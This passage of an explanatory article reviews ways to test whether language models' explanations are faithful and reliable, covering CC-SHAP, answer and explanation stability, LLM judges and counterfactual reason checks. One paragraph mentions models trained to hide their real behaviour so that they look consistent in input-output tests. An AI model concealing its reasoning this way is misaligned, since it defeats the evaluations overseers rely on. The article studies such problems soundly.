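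φ(j) = Σ w(S) × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ], with w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of words, S is a selection that doesn't include word j, |S| is the number of words in it, and v is the label's probability when only the selected words are visible. (The formula in Parcalabescu and Frank's paper omits a factor of n, but this cancels out in the next step. Language models also work with tokens, which are often only parts of words.)

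Take an email that consists of the three words "verify your account", which a model labels as phishing. Suppose the label has these probabilities:

| Visible words | Probability of "phishing" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| verify | 0.68 |
| your | 0.46 |
| account | 0.56 |
| verify, your | 0.64 |
| verify, account | 0.86 |
| your, account | 0.52 |
| all three | 0.82 |

Revealing "verify" adds 0.18 when "account" is hidden and 0.30 when it is visible. With three words, the weights are 1/3 when no other word is visible, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 for both. The Shapley value of "verify" is therefore

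0.18/3 + 0.18/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.30/3 = 0.24.

The same calculation gives 0.12 for "account" and −0.04 for "your", so "your" makes the label slightly less likely. The three values add up to 0.32, which is the difference between the label's probability with all the words visible and its probability with none visible.

The next step is to turn these values into shares, because the model may give its label a probability of 0.82 and a word of its explanation only 0.05. Each share is a value divided by the sum of the absolute values. That sum is 0.40, so the shares are 0.6 for "verify", −0.1 for "your" and 0.3 for "account".

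An explanation usually has many words, and the program repeats the procedure for each of them. Suppose the explanation is just "Account theft". The shares of "verify", "your" and "account" might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the first word of the explanation, and 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5 for the second. Their averages across the two words are 0.3, 0 and 0.6.

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the label, p, and the average shares for the explanation, e:

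CC-SHAP = Σ p(j) e(j) / ( √Σ p(j)² × √Σ e(j)² )

In the example, the score is (0.18 + 0 + 0.18) / (√0.46 × √0.45), or about 0.79. The score is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites. It is fairly high even though the label depended most on "verify" and the explanation most on "account", because both words counted in favour of both outputs.

Three words allow only eight selections, but a hundred tokens allow about 10³⁰. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore test a random sample of 2n + 1 selections for n tokens, or 201 for a hundred. A single example still took around four minutes, and they used only 100 examples per task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses CC-SHAP only to evaluate explanations, because the measure takes too much computation to use in training.

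### How to read a score

In a later paper on models that also process images, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) describe a CC-SHAP score of 0 as meaning that the contributions are uncorrelated. That isn't quite right, because CC-SHAP uses cosine similarity, which, unlike correlation, doesn't compare each number with the average of its set. Suppose the shares of three words are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the label and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the explanation. The label depends most on the first word and the explanation on the last, and the correlation is −0.5, but CC-SHAP is 0.97. A score near 1 is easy to reach when many words each contribute a little in the same direction.

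Turning contributions into shares also removes their size. The shares could look the same whether the email raised the label's probability by 0.003 or by 0.3 in total. Parcalabescu and Frank similarly noticed that when a word in the explanation hardly depends on the input, tiny contributions can become large shares. They added a check for such cases, which they describe as very rare.

A similar loss occurs when the model writes its explanation after the label. The prompt then contains the original input, the label and a question such as "Why did you choose (B)?", but CC-SHAP compares only the contributions of the original input. Even if the explanation depended almost entirely on the label, the score would reflect only how the remaining influence was divided among the words of the email.

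### Necessary but not sufficient

Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They argue that in a faithful explanation, the input words must contribute to the explanation much as they contributed to the prediction. If the label depended on the link in an email and the explanation on the greeting, the explanation can hardly describe how the model reached the label.

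Matching word contributions aren't enough to show that an explanation describes how the model chose the label, because the model can use the same words differently in each task. It might use "bank" to recognise a familiar type of legitimate email, then use "bank" again to write a sentence about the sender's reputation, which had nothing to do with the label. Parcalabescu and Frank mention models trained to hide their real behaviour, which could appear consistent in every test that looks only at inputs and outputs. They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, whose story may stay consistent only because the officer hasn't asked the right question.

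A faithful explanation need not depend on each word as much as the label does. To write "the sender claims to be Chase Bank", a model has to take the name from the email, even if it would have given the same label to an email from any other bank. The name then contributes more to the explanation than to the label, but the explanation could still be faithful. In all four image models that Parcalabescu and Frank studied, the image contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers. This difference lowers the agreement, but it could be partly because explaining an answer takes more detail than giving it.

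No one can look up the true reasons for a model's prediction and check faithfulness scores against them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, addressed this problem by changing the facts a model relies on. For example, they might make one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because London is the capital" is faithful for the second copy and unfaithful for the first. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

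Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures, including CC-SHAP, on four tasks and found that all of them often failed to beat random guessing. Measures with a continuous score did better than those that only pass or fail an explanation, which is a point in favour of CC-SHAP's design. In the main experiments, though, they wrote the explanations themselves to fit the changed facts, so the measures might perform differently on explanations that models produce.

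Like the formal definition of consistency, CC-SHAP doesn't use the true label, so any relation with accuracy has to show up in data.

### Accuracy and CC-SHAP in 11 models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks. Ten were the base and instruction-trained chat versions of five models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, and the eleventh was GPT-2, an older model. They found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not more consistent. They didn't correlate consistency with accuracy, but the correlation can easily be calculated from their tables, which give both figures for every model.

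Spearman's rank correlation suits this purpose because it uses only the order of the models. Rank the models from 1 to 11 on accuracy and again on CC-SHAP, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n).

For E-SNLI with the label first, the squared differences add up to 119, so ρ = 1 − 714/1320, or about 0.46. A value of 1 would mean that the two orders were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated. These are the results for all five tasks, adjusted for ties:

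| Task | Label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Disambiguation QA (whom a pronoun refers to) | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Causal judgement | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Logical deduction | −0.02 | 0.04 |

When the label comes first, the correlations range from about zero to moderately positive. When the explanation comes first, the correlation for causal judgement changes from the strongest positive one to a negative one of almost the same size. It is hard to see a general rule in these results.

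With only eleven models, a correlation must be above about 0.62 or below −0.62 to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance, and none of the ten correlations does. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.46 on E-SNLI runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. A single model can also change a correlation a lot. On ComVE, leaving out the chat version of Falcon 7B, which had the highest CC-SHAP score and the lowest accuracy, raises the correlation from 0.02 to 0.37.

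The accuracy figures are uncertain too. On E-SNLI a random guess is right a third of the time, and six of the 11 models did no better when the label came first. With 100 examples, an accuracy of 33% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so part of the ranking is due to chance.

With the label first, the chat version had a higher CC-SHAP score than its base model in 22 of 25 comparisons (five pairs on five tasks) and higher accuracy in 16. Chat training may therefore have improved both, which would produce a positive correlation among the 11 models even if attribution agreement had no bearing on whether an answer was right.

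### Newer models and compressed copies

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, report CC-SHAP and accuracy for six more capable models. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The tasks included E-SNLI and HealthFC. In HealthFC, a model reads a document and decides whether a health claim is true, false or unknown.

| Model | E-SNLI: CC-SHAP | E-SNLI: accuracy | HealthFC: CC-SHAP | HealthFC: accuracy |
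|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 87.4% | 0.772 | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.819 | 69.5% | 0.804 | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.835 | 88.4% | 0.808 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.876 | 78.8% | 0.826 | 51.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.742 | 34.5% | 0.745 | 59.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.741 | 60.5% | 0.409 | 67.1% |

The rank correlation between CC-SHAP score and accuracy is 0.71 on E-SNLI and −0.75 on HealthFC. Both are large, but neither is statistically significant with only six models. The signs differ because the two Llama models, which had the lowest CC-SHAP scores on both tasks, were the least accurate on E-SNLI and the most accurate on HealthFC. The correlations therefore mostly reflect a difference between two model families.

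The study's main purpose was to test quantisation, which stores a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely to save memory. This also allows a comparison between copies of the same model, without the many other differences between Llama and Qwen. On average, quantisation lowered CC-SHAP by only 0.05, but a few copies changed much more. In one 4-bit copy of Llama3-70B, CC-SHAP on E-SNLI fell from 0.741 to 0.278, while accuracy rose slightly, from 60.5% to 62.4%. An 8-bit copy kept most of its CC-SHAP score, at 0.628, but its accuracy fell to 38.4%.

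A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B had a higher CC-SHAP score than the original on both tasks, by 0.08 on E-SNLI and 0.10 on HealthFC. Its accuracy rose by 9 percentage points on E-SNLI and fell by almost 9 on HealthFC. These are the most striking cases from a large table, so they don't describe the usual effect of quantisation. But they show that attribution agreement can change a lot while accuracy barely changes, and that accuracy can fall sharply when agreement changes only modestly.

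### The phishing study

Kuikel and colleagues took their 20 phishing emails from a public collection and their 20 legitimate ones from the archive of the energy company Enron. This table supplements the averages given earlier with the standard deviations of the scores and 95% confidence intervals for the accuracy. The intervals were calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

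| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Correct, phishing | Correct, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.966 ± 0.030 | 0.978 ± 0.017 | 8 of 20 (22–61%) | 20 of 20 (84–100%) |
| Llama 8B | 0.955 ± 0.052 | 0.974 ± 0.014 | 6 of 20 (15–52%) | 20 of 20 (84–100%) |
| Wizard 7B | 0.123 ± 0.091 | 0.192 ± 0.128 | 16 of 20 (58–92%) | 19 of 20 (76–99%) |

The most informative comparison is within the Llama models. Llama 7B misjudged 12 of the 20 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones, but its average score differed by only 0.012 between the two groups. For Llama 8B, which misjudged 14 phishing emails, the difference was 0.019. Both differences are about one and a half times their standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. If low attribution agreement were a clear sign of an error, the scores should have differed more, because both models got most of the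 phishing emails wrong.

The score could still be useful for finding errors, because only the order of the scores matters, and a tiny difference could put every correct label above every wrong one. But with 8 correct and 12 wrong labels, a standard deviation of 0.030 means that the two groups' averages can't be more than about 0.06 apart. Some of the variation is probably noise, since CC-SHAP relies on a random sample of hidden words.

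The comparison between models is harder to interpret. Wizard labelled 16 of the 20 phishing emails correctly and Llama 7B labelled 8, a difference that is unlikely to be pure luck (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.02). The results don't distinguish the two Llama models. But Wizard's advantage may come less from skill at detecting phishing than from the models' tendency to choose one label over the other. Llama 7B called 32 of the 40 emails legitimate, Llama 8B 34 and Wizard 23. Kuikel and colleagues also mention a possible bias towards "legitimate".

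The models' accuracy ranking also depends on their training. Kuikel and colleagues measured CC-SHAP on the baseline models, before training them to classify emails. After that training, Llama 8B labelled 93.3% of the validation emails correctly, Llama 7B 90.9% and Wizard 83.7%, so the models with high baseline CC-SHAP scores were now the more accurate ones. The study doesn't report CC-SHAP scores for the trained models, so it's unclear whether their explanations still agreed with their labels. BERT, a much smaller and older model that doesn't write explanations, was the most accurate at 98.6%.

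The Llama scores are also puzzlingly high. Llama 7B averaged 0.966 in the phishing study. It is the base version of Llama 2, which Parcalabescu and Frank had also tested. With the label first, its average scores on their five tasks ranged from −0.14 to −0.04, and no model in their study averaged more than 0.26 on any task.

The models in Wang and colleagues' study had similarly high scores on E-SNLI, from 0.74 to 0.88, where Parcalabescu and Frank's models had scored between −0.11 and 0.18. But a model's score can differ greatly between tasks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.843 on E-SNLI and 0.039 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, while Llama3-8B scored 0.742 on E-SNLI and 0.946 on ECQA.

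The prompts, the method of hiding words and the length of the inputs could all affect the cosine similarity. Kuikel and colleagues replaced hidden words with a padding token, a blank normally used to fill unused space. If almost any visible word made both the label and the explanation more likely than a row of blanks did, many words would make small positive contributions to both, and the cosine similarity would be high. This is only a guess, but it means that comparing a score of 0.97 in one study with 0.1 in another doesn't show which model's explanations fit its labels better. Even within the phishing study, the gap between Llama and Wizard may partly reflect how each model reacts to blanks.

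### Why comparing models does not settle single decisions

Suppose that all these problems were solved, and that a large, careful study found that models with more attribution agreement were less accurate. It would still be possible for agreement to be a good sign in every one of those models. Here is an invented example with two models that each label 1,000 emails, where "consistent" means a CC-SHAP score above some threshold:

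| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 900 emails, 60% correct | 300 emails, 95% correct |
| Inconsistent | 100 emails, 30% correct | 700 emails, 80% correct |
| All | 570 correct (57%) | 845 correct (84.5%) |

Model A is consistent three times as often as Model B but far less accurate, so choosing the more consistent model would be a mistake. Within Model A, however, consistent labels are twice as likely to be correct as inconsistent ones, and within Model B, 95% of consistent labels are correct, compared with 80% of inconsistent ones. It therefore makes sense for users of either model to check the inconsistent cases first.

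Combining the two sets of emails would make consistency look like a slight disadvantage, although it is an advantage in both models. Of the 1,200 consistent labels, 825 (69%) are correct, compared with 590 (74%) of the 800 inconsistent labels. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because most of the consistent labels come from the weaker model.

The example also shows that a model can be more consistent and still have a less useful consistency score. In Model A, 95% of correct labels and 84% of wrong ones are consistent, a likelihood ratio of 1.13. In Model B, the figures are 34% and 10%, a ratio of about 3.5, so a consistent label from Model B is much stronger evidence that the label is correct.

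Consistency can also appear to predict accuracy only because models differ. Suppose one model is consistent 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the first is more accurate. Consistent labels would be correct more often overall, even if consistent and inconsistent labels were correct equally often within each model. The score would then be useless for deciding which of a model's labels to check.

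To test whether a high score makes a particular label more trustworthy, researchers need a score and a true label for each prediction. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of correct and wrong predictions, using measures of attribution agreement that need less compute, and found that the averages were almost the same.

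## Whether the explanation stays the same when the question is asked again

Measuring explanation stability requires running the model several times on the same input. The runs differ because language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

A model's answers and its reasons can vary independently. In ten runs on the fake Chase survey, a model might answer "legitimate" every time but cite the subject line in five runs and the link in the other five. Or it might cite the friendly tone in all ten runs but treat it as a sign of phishing in only half of them. Most research looks only at whether the answers agree, because answers are much easier to compare than explanations. Measuring explanation stability is worthwhile only if it reveals something the answers don't.

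### Why correct answers tend to repeat

Suppose a model gets a maths problem right in 40% of runs. If the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, each wrong answer appears in 5% of runs, and with enough runs the correct answer will be the most common. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer will be the most common instead, even though a single run is just as likely to be correct as in the first case.

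Random slips, such as a miscopied digit, tend to produce different wrong answers. This is why majority voting, also called self-consistency, often improves accuracy, and why agreement among answers often suggests that they are right. Both effects depend on errors being mostly random, because a systematic error, such as a misunderstood formula, produces the same wrong answer each time.

With only two labels, all wrong runs give the same answer. If a model labels an email correctly in 70% of runs, a majority vote over five runs is right 84% of the time. The vote is right only 16% of the time if the model labels the email correctly in 30% of runs, so voting lowers accuracy on that email.

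Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often errors repeat. For each problem, the collision index is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / [ n × (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n(a) is how many of them give answer a. If three of five wrong answers are 12 and the others are 15 and 20, C is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4), or 0.3.

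Althoubi ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model eight times per problem on five benchmarks, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off and the model's parameters unchanged. Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The model made fewer mistakes when it reasoned, but the remaining ones were more likely to recur. The index also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems both modes got wrong at least twice, so the increase was not just due to the two modes failing on different problems.

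Agreement among answers still predicted accuracy well. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four benchmarks, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. These values are far above the 0.53 to 0.55 for label support in the results discussed earlier, although the models and tasks are different.

Lucky guesses lower the maximum AUROC for classifiers. Suppose a phishing filter reliably labels 60% of emails and guesses the rest, so it is right 80% of the time. A quarter of its correct labels are then lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output can distinguish them from unlucky ones. Even if every reliable label ranks above every error, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.875. Althoubi calculated a limit of 0.735 for one weak model on a four-option science test, where agreement reached 0.605.

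On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) says voting backfires when the majority answer from 64 runs is less accurate than a single run. According to Althoubi, this happened on 57% of the problems in that science test for one small model and 66% for another. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.38 on questions about videos, compared with 78.54 for a single ordinary run, because the same misreadings recurred, such as counting something twice when it appeared in two shots.

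### Becker and Soatto's stable explanations

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, used repeated explanations to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but their method is simple, and they measured the effect of each part of it.

The model first writes five explanations for a multiple-choice question, each followed by an answer, which the program discards. The model then judges each explanation separately, with the question as the premise and the explanation as the hypothesis. The probability it gives to "true" becomes the explanation's weight, w. Next, the program puts each explanation into a new prompt with the question and records the probability of every answer option. The confidence in an answer a is the weighted average of these probabilities:

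confidence(a) = Σ w(i) × P(a | question, explanation i) / Σ w(i)

Suppose three explanations for an email have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "phishing". The confidence in "phishing" is (0.81 + 0.48 + 0.03) / 1.8, or about 0.73. Without the weights it would be 0.60.

The weights are meant to reduce the influence of explanations that sound fluent but don't fit the question. Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 defend both correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. The explanations for incorrect answers were almost as probable per word as those for correct answers, but some had distinctly lower entailment scores.

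Becker and Soatto's method never compares one explanation with another, although they call these explanations stable. Five completely different explanations produce high confidence if they all lead to the same answer, so the method measures something closer to answer agreement than to explanation stability.

Becker and Soatto compared two versions of their method, one with a plain prompt for explanations and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with four other measures. "Stated confidence" is a number the model gives along with its answer. "Several guesses" asks for five answers with a probability for each. "Answer probability" comes directly from the model's output, and "answer agreement" is the share of five step-by-step runs that give the same answer. These are the AUROC values for GPT-3.5:

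| Measure | Common sense | Misconceptions | Medicine | Law | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.607 | 0.671 | 0.591 | 0.617 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Several guesses | 0.690 | 0.612 | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.616 | 0.619 |
| Answer probability | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.768 | 0.667 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Answer agreement | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.781 | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.789 |
| Stable explanations | 0.779 | 0.853 | 0.798 | 0.736 | 0.834 | 0.800 |
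| Stable explanations, step by step | 0.767 | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

And for GPT-4:

| Measure | Common sense | Misconceptions | Medicine | Law | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.724 | 0.747 | 0.679 | 0.560 | 0.644 | 0.671 |
| Several guesses | 0.736 | 0.849 | 0.709 | 0.601 | 0.758 | 0.731 |
| Answer probability | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.757 | 0.859 | 0.797 |
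| Answer agreement | 0.734 | 0.794 | 0.830 | 0.768 | 0.877 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.875 | 0.948 | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.859 |
| Stable explanations, step by step | 0.849 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.713 | 0.882 | 0.852 |

For GPT-3.5, stable explanations were barely better than answer agreement on average. The advantage was larger for GPT-4, but that test had only 100 questions per subject. GPT-4 got 92% of the physics questions right, so the physics figures are based on about eight wrong answers. It got about 15 wrong on the misconceptions, so an AUROC of 0.8 there has a margin of error of at least 0.1.

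Part of the advantage may also come from finer scores, since averaged probabilities rarely tie. Five runs can produce only a few levels of agreement, so many answers tie, and Becker and Soatto broke those ties at random.

A test on GPT-3.5 compared the entailment weights alone, the averaged probabilities alone, and both together. Law is left out here because the published result for the full method matches the one for the step-by-step version. Over the other four subjects, the average AUROC was 0.775 with only the weights, 0.813 with only the averaged probabilities and 0.816 with both, so almost all of the benefit came from averaging the probabilities. Weighting the votes by entailment made them less informative than plain answer agreement, which averaged 0.799 on the same subjects.

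Althoubi found a similar result with other kinds of weights. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, weighting votes by a confidence signal never significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

The order of answer and explanation mattered more than the weights. When GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations after the answer instead of before it, the average AUROC of Becker and Soatto's method fell from 0.800 to 0.766. An explanation written after an answer may only justify it, as in Ye and Durrett's experiment.

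### Comparing the explanations themselves

A method called COTA, short for chain-of-thought agreement, does compare explanations with each other. It splits them into steps and uses an entailment model to look for matches:

agreement = (matched steps in the first + matched steps in the second) / (all steps in both)

Suppose one explanation has three steps and the other has two. If two of the first explanation's steps and both of the second's have a match in the other, then four of the five steps match and the agreement is 0.8. The final score is the average agreement between the original explanation and several new ones.

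*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested COTA and many other methods on open-ended questions, using five samples per question and four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. COTA's AUROC averaged 0.70, while eleven methods that compare sampled answers averaged between 0.76 and 0.78. On this evidence, comparing explanations was less useful than comparing answers.

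Wang and Zhang think COTA's matching is too strict, because two sound explanations can reach the same conclusion by different steps. For instance, one explanation for labeling an email as phishing might be based on its sender and another on its link. COTA would treat the difference as uncertainty, although two independent reasons for a label should probably increase confidence.

PathWeight, a 2025 method, partly avoids this problem. It merges equivalent steps from all the explanations into one network, and scores an answer higher when more paths lead to it and when those paths run through steps that many explanations share. Its average AUROC was 0.76, about the same as the weakest method that compares answers. SteerConf had the best result, 0.83, without using the explanations. It prompts the model to be more or less cautious, then combines the model's stated confidence with how much its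 answers and confidence vary.

*Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) also represents explanations as networks, but it compares its uncertainty scores with faithfulness, not accuracy. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the method calculates the distance between every pair of networks and uses the variance of those distances to measure uncertainty. If five explanations all differ greatly from each other but by the same amount, the variance is therefore zero and the model appears certain.

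Other recent methods avoid comparing whole explanations. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the reasoning up to a certain point and resamples only the next step, because long reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps and each step depends on what came before. *SABER* (2026) continues unfinished reasoning in both neutral and adversarial ways, and stops early if the predictions and the model's confidence hardly change. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) needs only one run. It predicts whether an answer is correct from how the model's uncertainty rises or falls during the reasoning, with an AUROC 11.5% higher than an earlier method's.

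### Giving one model's explanation to another

An explanation can also be tested by giving it to other models, which should reach the same answer if its reasons are good. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tried this with five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took one model's reasoning, used another model to remove any sentence that stated the answer, and inserted the rest where the receiving model's own reasoning would go. One of their tests used 100 medical calculations based on patient notes.

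Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between pairs of models from 25% to as much as 66%, but accuracy changed much less. The five models averaged 29% accuracy without any reasoning and 32% with their own. They averaged 37% to 39% with reasoning from the three larger models and 23% or 24% with reasoning from the two smaller ones. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning but only 24% with the smallest model's.

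Much of the agreement must have been on wrong answers. Two models can agree on a correct answer only if both are right, and average accuracy never exceeded 41% in any condition. So when pairs agreed 66% of the time, they gave the same wrong answer at least 25% of the time.

Pal and colleagues then trained two small models on the medical calculations with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and gave the reasoning from before and after training to the same five models:

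| Source of the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the five models | Agreement among the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

With the DeepSeek model's reasoning, agreement more than tripled while accuracy stayed the same. With Llama's, both rose. Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are "separable properties" that can vary independently. The DeepSeek result does show that agreement can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy, but two models are not enough to say how often one changes without the other. The DeepSeek model also started unusually low, with its reasoning leading to less agreement than the 25% baseline before training, so part of the increase may be a recovery from confusing explanations.

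### Judges that repeat their scores

Researchers often use language models to grade text, including explanations. How consistently a model scores the same text depends partly on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same output on every run, whether it is right or wrong, so identical scores alone do not show that a grader is reliable.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared repeatability with human judgement. GPT-2, a very small model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100, and two models that can run on a local computer scored each one three times using the same written criteria.

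| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overestimate | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama-3-8B was the more repeatable judge, but its scores were further from those of the human raters. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967, which is high for open-ended text. The two judges also agreed more with each other, at 0.531, than either did with the human raters. They may therefore share some errors, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

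Agreement with the human scores varied by subject. Qwen's correlation was 0.678 for factual questions and 0.132 for writing, while Llama's was 0.592 for factual questions and 0.026 for mathematics. Repeating the scoring three times didn't reveal these errors. Larger judges may well do better, and responses from a stronger model than GPT-2 could give different results.

### The same mistake for the same reason

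In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) counted how many errors repeat in more capable models. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in the original wording and in altered versions, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. They counted answers as consistent if agreement across the versions was at least 0.8 out of 1.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
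|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94.2% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 66.3% |

(These cases come from only 800 questions, so they are not independent.)

An inconsistent answer had about eight times higher odds of being wrong than a consistent one. But consistency was only weak evidence that an answer was correct, because 60% of wrong answers were also consistent, compared with 93% of correct ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so knowing that an answer was consistent raised the chance that it was correct from 91.3% to 94.2%.

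In 78% of the consistent errors, or about 940 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. A stricter threshold can't remove these. Even if it removed every other error and kept all 21,156 correct answers, 95.7% of the remaining answers would be correct (21,156 / (21,156 + 940)).

A second model can catch some repeated errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding disagreement between models to a measure of GPT-4o's agreement with itself raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70. But models often fail on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

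Comparing explanations across runs could help detect a repeated wrong answer only if the reasons change. Suppose a phishing filter processes 1,000 emails ten times each and labels 900 correctly, with stable reasons. Of the 100 errors, 40 are borderline emails for which the label and the reasons keep changing. The other 60 are fake bank surveys, which the filter calls legitimate in all ten runs, each time giving the reason that "the sender's name matches the bank".

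If a person checks and corrects the 40 unstable cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. The remaining 960 emails include the 60 mislabeled fake surveys, whose explanations are exactly as stable as those of the 900 correct labels. Running the filter a hundred times instead of ten would not change this. The AUROC of explanation stability is 0.70 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5), because the 40 unstable errors rank below every correct label and the 60 stable errors tie with the correct labels.

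The filter is much less accurate on bank surveys than these averages suggest. Suppose the 900 correct labels include 20 real surveys, which the filter also marks as legitimate because the sender's name matches the bank. Only 20 of the 80 emails with this explanation are legitimate, so the label is right for only 25% of them, even though both the label and the reason are the same in every run.

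## Whether the stated reasons drive the decision

To measure reason dependence, a tester changes a part of the input that the model cited as a reason, such as the link in an email, and runs the model again. Unlike CC-SHAP, this test doesn't need the model's probabilities, and it examines only the reasons the model gave.

A 2026 study of medical questions found that decisions were less reliable when they depended on their stated reasons, although this result may be due to how the study tested the reasons.

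### Removing a reason, or keeping only that reason

Deleting the link tests whether it was necessary for the label. Keeping the link and deleting the other evidence tests whether it was sufficient. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests on eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, four of them GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

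In one task, the models matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts, each with three or four risky passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each time, the model listed the three factors that had influenced it most, in order. The researchers then changed the input and ran the model three times to calculate two scores for each factor:

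necessity = share of runs in which the output changes when only this factor changes

sufficiency = share of runs in which the output stays the same when only this factor remains

The models' rankings were partly right. For the advisers, the correlation between the stated order and the measured scores averaged 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. For the risk ratings, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In 58% of the adviser cases, at least one unlisted factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three factors the model had listed. This is a strict test because it compares the strongest of 15 unlisted factors with the weakest of three listed ones. On average, the three listed factors had a necessity score of 0.58, and the three strongest unlisted factors had a score of 0.56.

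A tester can also let the model propose the change. For example, the model might rewrite a phishing email into one it would label legitimate, then label the new version in a separate session. If the label doesn't change, the model was wrong about what its decision depended on. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this counterfactual check alongside redaction, which blanks out the words that the model called important.

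*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off when models edit an input to change their own decision. Models usually rewrote so much that the label was bound to change, which explains little. Smaller edits were less likely to change the label. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models more often found edits that changed their own decisions. Prompts that guided the edit with a rationale led to smaller edits, closer to what people would choose, but these edits changed the decision less often.

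None of this shows whether the decisions were correct. Pawar and colleagues' invented clients, for example, have no correct adviser.

### The clinical study

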